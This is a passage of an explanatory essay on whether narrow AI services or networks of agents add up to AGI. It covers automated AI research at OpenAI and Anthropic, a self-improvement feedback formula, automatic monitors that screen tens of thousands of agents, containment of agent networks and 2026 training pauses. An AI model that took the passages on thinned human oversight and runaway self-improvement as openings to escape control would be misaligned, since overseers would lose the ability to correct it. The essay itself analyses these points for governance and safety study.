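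He also separates developing AI from using it. One service might write training code, another might test the result and a third might look for failures. Together they could improve AI very quickly, even though none of them rewrites itself. The finished translation system wouldn't need to be able to do AI research.

Drexler has an answer to Branwen's economic argument. He agrees that speed pushes people to hand over tactical decisions, in markets and on battlefields. But he argues that people have much less reason to give up control of strategic decisions, because these allow more time, the stakes are higher, and people can evaluate an AI's advice before following it. He adds that human guidance is part of what makes a service valuable, because somebody has to explain what the customer wants.

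The third premise is the weakest. Launching a product involves design, advertising, pricing and hiring, so something has to coordinate the services that handle them. Drexler treats coordination as another service, but a coordinator that accepts the goal "launch this product" and directs all the other services would look a lot like a general agent. He acknowledges there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and he expects people to build AGI unless someone actively prevents it.

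Drexler's system would also have general ability. He writes that "comprehensive" in "comprehensive AI services" means effectively the same as "general" in AGI. He wants to avoid putting all that ability into one agent with its own goals.

His prediction has come half true, since businesses do use AI for bounded jobs but usually run those jobs on general models. This weakens one of the safety benefits he hoped for, that independent systems would check each other's work. If the agent that pays an invoice and the agent that reviews the payment run on the same model, they may both misread the same line.

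### Could many narrow agents add up to AGI?

*Distributional AGI Safety*, a 2025 paper by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, argues that general ability might first appear in a network of agents that each fall short of AGI. It calls this "patchwork AGI". In its example, one agent divides up the work of producing a financial report, a second finds news and company filings, a third extracts the figures and a fourth writes code to analyse trends. The first agent then combines the results into a report that none of them could have produced alone.

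They think economics favours such networks. A frontier model costs too much for most tasks, so businesses will buy cheaper specialists and software that sends each task to the right one. Shared standards for how agents communicate make this easier. A better system for dividing up tasks could make the network much more capable quite suddenly, even if none of the agents changed.

The agents' abilities have to be complementary for this to work. Suppose each of five agents can do 40% of all tasks. If their abilities are independent, the chance that at least one agent can do a given task is:

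1 − 0.6⁵ = 92%

If the agents all run on the same model and fail at the same tasks, the figure stays at 40%. Tomašev and colleagues say that copies of one model may coordinate more easily, but they will also tend to have the same gaps. Different tools and instructions can fill some of these gaps, but they can't easily supply an ability that every agent lacks, unless the agents can break the task into parts that don't require it.

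The economic case is also less certain than they suggest. Maintaining several specialised models can cost a small firm more than it saves, so many firms will keep using one general model for everything. But large companies could build networks like these, and a network can include general models too.

A patchwork AGI might arrive without anyone noticing. A developer can test a single model before releasing it, but agents from many companies could start working together without anyone having planned it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems in many fields that no member could solve alone, and for lasting clusters of agents that communicate heavily. The network would still count as a weaker kind of patchwork AGI if people did physical or highly specialised jobs for it, as long as the agents set the goals.

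Testing each agent separately would not make such a network safe. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) calls for monitoring that can detect AGI-level ability whether it appears in one system or in many. Tomašev and colleagues would keep agent markets apart from the open internet, real financial systems and critical infrastructure, and have people check outputs before they affect the outside world. Those checks would bring back the delays that Branwen argues companies will want to remove.

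AGI would remain possible even if every agent in the economy were narrow. Avoiding it might also require limits on how agents connect. Few businesses would welcome those limits, because much of agents' usefulness comes from connecting them.

### Agents that do AI research

The most direct route from commercial agents to AGI is through AI research. The agents that companies sell to programmers can also write code for the next model. If that model makes research faster, the one after it may arrive sooner. Customers also help pay for this research, including those who use agents only for narrow tasks such as checking invoices.

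In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher's agents used more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices.

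These figures measure effort, which can be wasted. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was only a tiny part of the agents' output, and people still set the research priorities.

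According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is AL4 on Anthropic's automation scale, which runs from AL0, where AI does nothing, to AL5, where it works without people. More than 90% of the work was at or above AL3, where AI collaborates closely with a person, but none had reached AL5.

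Both companies assessed themselves. Anthropic based its figure on internal records such as messages between staff. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges there is no standard method for such measurements and that using AI to evaluate AI's work is risky. OpenAI also used an AI agent to classify which tasks had succeeded. The rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to be only measurement error, but the exact figure deserves little confidence.

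Amdahl's law applies here too. If the 26% were a share of working time, and Claude did that share instantly with nothing else changed, research would go only 1 / (1 − 0.26) = 1.35 times as fast. Help with the other 74% would increase the speedup. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but did not believe it was going twice as fast.

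Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. Human review then became the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Computing power is another limit, because researchers who think of ten times as many experiments can't run them all with the same number of chips.

METR (2026), an outside reviewer, concluded that the evidence in Anthropic's February report on automated research didn't adequately support the report's conclusion. METR objected to the small sample and the wording of a survey about how staff used the models. It also argued that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of AI speeding up research substantially before automating all of it. The August estimate is newer, but this last point still applies because someone who waits for AL5 before worrying could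 miss a large acceleration at AL4.

### When would the progress feed itself?

Faster research doesn't necessarily lead to runaway progress. Suppose one improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement r times as large, which produces another r² times as large, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total is:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

At r = 0.5, the loop doubles the original improvement and then fades. At r = 0.9, it multiplies the improvement by ten. At r = 1 or more, the total has no limit, so progress would sustain itself until something else, such as a shortage of chips, stopped it.

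The formula is a great simplification, since r would change as easy discoveries ran out or AI took over more of the work. But it shows why the companies' figures can't settle the matter. Claude could lead half of Anthropic's research while r stayed well below 1, if each new improvement was much harder to find than the last. To estimate r, researchers would need to know how much the extra research improved the models, separately from the effect of extra computing power. OpenAI admits that its computing power has grown significantly since 2025, which makes its rising number of experiments hard to interpret.

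According to The Decoder, Anthropic describes three possible futures: progress stalls, AI keeps making research more efficient under human direction, or AI takes over its own development. The company places itself on the second path. Even on that path, agents short of AGI would help build more general systems.

Automated research also changes human oversight. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. Mint reports that an automatic monitor checked every action and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for further automated review, and people saw about 50 of the most serious. This is close to what Branwen predicted. People still supervise the system as a whole, but they can't approve each step without losing most of the speed.

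### Drawing a line around narrow systems

A society that wanted to keep AI narrower would need a rule that inspectors could check. The rule would also have to remain in force despite competitive pressure, and the added safety should be worth the benefits given up.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes that nobody should build systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Systems with one or two of these would still be allowed, such as AlphaFold, which is highly capable but narrow, or a self-driving car, which is autonomous but can only drive.

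The difficult case is a system that is general and intelligent but not autonomous, such as a chatbot. A programmer can turn it into an agent by adding a loop and some tools, as in the invoice example. An inspector who examined only the model would miss these additions, so a rule about autonomy has to cover how people use the model.

Aguirre's limits on computing power are easier to check. He proposes capping the training of a model at about 10²⁷ operations, limiting how fast a system can run, and making developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine all three properties. Regulators can estimate computing power from chips and electricity use, but it is only a rough guide to ability. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, a model trained at the cap four years from now would match one trained today with 3⁴ = 81 times the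 cap. The cap would have to keep falling to have the same effect. A network of smaller models might also get around it.

Max Tegmark, another of the institute's founders, argues in *The Hopium Wars* (2024) for "tool AI", which he defines as AI that people can control and that helps them achieve particular goals. He thinks it could provide most of what people want from AI, including better medicine and safer transport. He also argues that countries acting in their own interest would refuse to race towards AGI, because whoever built it first would lose control of it.

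AlphaFold supports Tegmark's claim about benefits, but his case is weaker for office work and mathematics, where general models now do best. His definition allows a general model if people can control it, but proving that they can is then the hard part. The argument from self-interest also works only if leaders share his view of the danger. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that President Trump has dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax".

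### A rule for police forces

A rule for one public service may be easier to apply than a worldwide one. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026) recommends that police forces use a narrow tool wherever one can do the job and they have the data and skills to build it. A force that chose a general model instead would have to record why no narrow tool would work. The paper is a preprint and has not yet been peer reviewed.

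Their case is a version of the generality-debt argument. To train a system that recognises faces, developers must define a correct answer, collect labelled examples and count the errors. They can then compare error rates between ethnic groups. A police force that asks a general model to summarise witness statements can skip these steps, because it only has to write a prompt.

Relins and Birks also think that human checking fails for this kind of work. An officer can compare a face match with other evidence, but may have to read all the statements to find out whether a summary has left out something important, in which case the summary has saved no time.

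They classify a system by its model, however narrow its job appears. If a general model does any step, the whole system counts as general-purpose. This gives inspectors a fairly clear test, since they only need to find out which models a system contains. Almost all of the agents Ng recommends would count as general-purpose.

The rule seems too strict in some cases, though. Suppose a general model reads crime reports and puts each into one of five categories. A force could test it on 1,000 labelled reports and compare error rates between groups, just as it would with a narrow classifier. The force would have to repeat the test whenever the supplier updated the model. But Relins and Birks' claim that nobody can measure accuracy when outputs are unbounded doesn't apply, because this task has only five possible outputs. Their argument about checking is strongest for summaries, where omissions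 are hard to see, and weaker for a draft letter that an officer can read in a minute.

Police forces don't compete for customers, so restraint is easier for them than for AI companies, but they do face tight budgets. Relins and Birks cite a British government estimate that fully digitising public services could save more than £45 billion a year, with AI automation as a major contributor. They accept that in many cases no narrow tool will be viable, because the data doesn't exist or development costs too much. They also want forces to pause the use of general models in operations until researchers have developed ways to test them on specific police tasks. That pause could be long, and without the time the models would save, officers might solve fewer crimes.

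### What governments have chosen

The European Union regulates general-purpose models but doesn't tell developers to prefer narrow ones. Its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce that risk, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Aguirre's proposed cap is a hundred times higher but would ban models above it, while a company can exceed the European threshold if it accepts the extra duties.

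These duties may push some developers towards smaller models, but they probably do little to change what an ordinary business buys. A firm that builds an invoice agent on another company's general model gets that model's abilities, usually without taking on the duties of its developer.

China's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 comes closer to Ng's advice. It promotes the use of AI in science, industry, consumer products and public services, and aims by 2027 to have agents and smart devices in use across more than 70% of the areas it targets. The plan gives priority to applications without giving up on AGI, since it sets no limit on general models and Chinese companies continue to develop them.

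### The pauses of 2026

The clearest examples of restraint in 2026 came from AI companies, but they had more to do with pace and security than with building narrower systems. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, Anthropic reported that it had paused some of its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. In September, after further incidents, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models more broadly. OpenAI had still released GPT-6.2 Astra by November.

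OpenAI's own figures show how limited such a pause can be. On 7 August, the company restricted Astra to more secure research systems because of the model's possible hacking skills. In the following week, the computing power that researchers used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but use on other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only about 2%, because the researchers had other uses for the chips. The restriction may still have made the research safer, since it kept the most dangerous model in better-protected systems.

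A rule that restricts only the most general models might have a similar effect. Companies could move their chips to smaller systems, as supporters of narrower AI want, or use the chips to develop methods for the next general model. To tell the difference, regulators would have to know what the companies' experiments were for as well as how much computing they used.

In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a wider slowdown in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wanted outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between the companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first of these without waiting for competitors, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had already called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, according to Kahn (2026) in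 *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

Amodei's proposal avoids having to define a narrow system, but "pace" needs a definition too. Companies could agree to limit computing power, how often they release models or the share of research that AI leads, but there are ways around each limit. For example, a company that released fewer models could keep developing more capable ones for its own use. Embedded evaluators would help if they could see internal models and publish their findings without the company's permission.

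Competition is a bigger obstacle. If only one company slows down, its competitors can catch up, and it may lose the revenue that pays for its safety research. The Next Web reports that Anthropic has called for a global, verifiable way to slow or pause frontier development. According to Ghaffary, Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued in response to Amodei that companies would pace themselves safely. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg recommended independent evaluators and advisers, and Trump rejected new rules.

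A slowdown does less harm than a permanent ban because it only delays the benefits. The delay still matters to people who are ill now and might have benefited from a treatment developed with AI. But much of the economic benefit from existing models has yet to arrive, because businesses take years to reorganise around them. They could keep reorganising during a pause in training larger models, as long as the pause still let them use existing ones.
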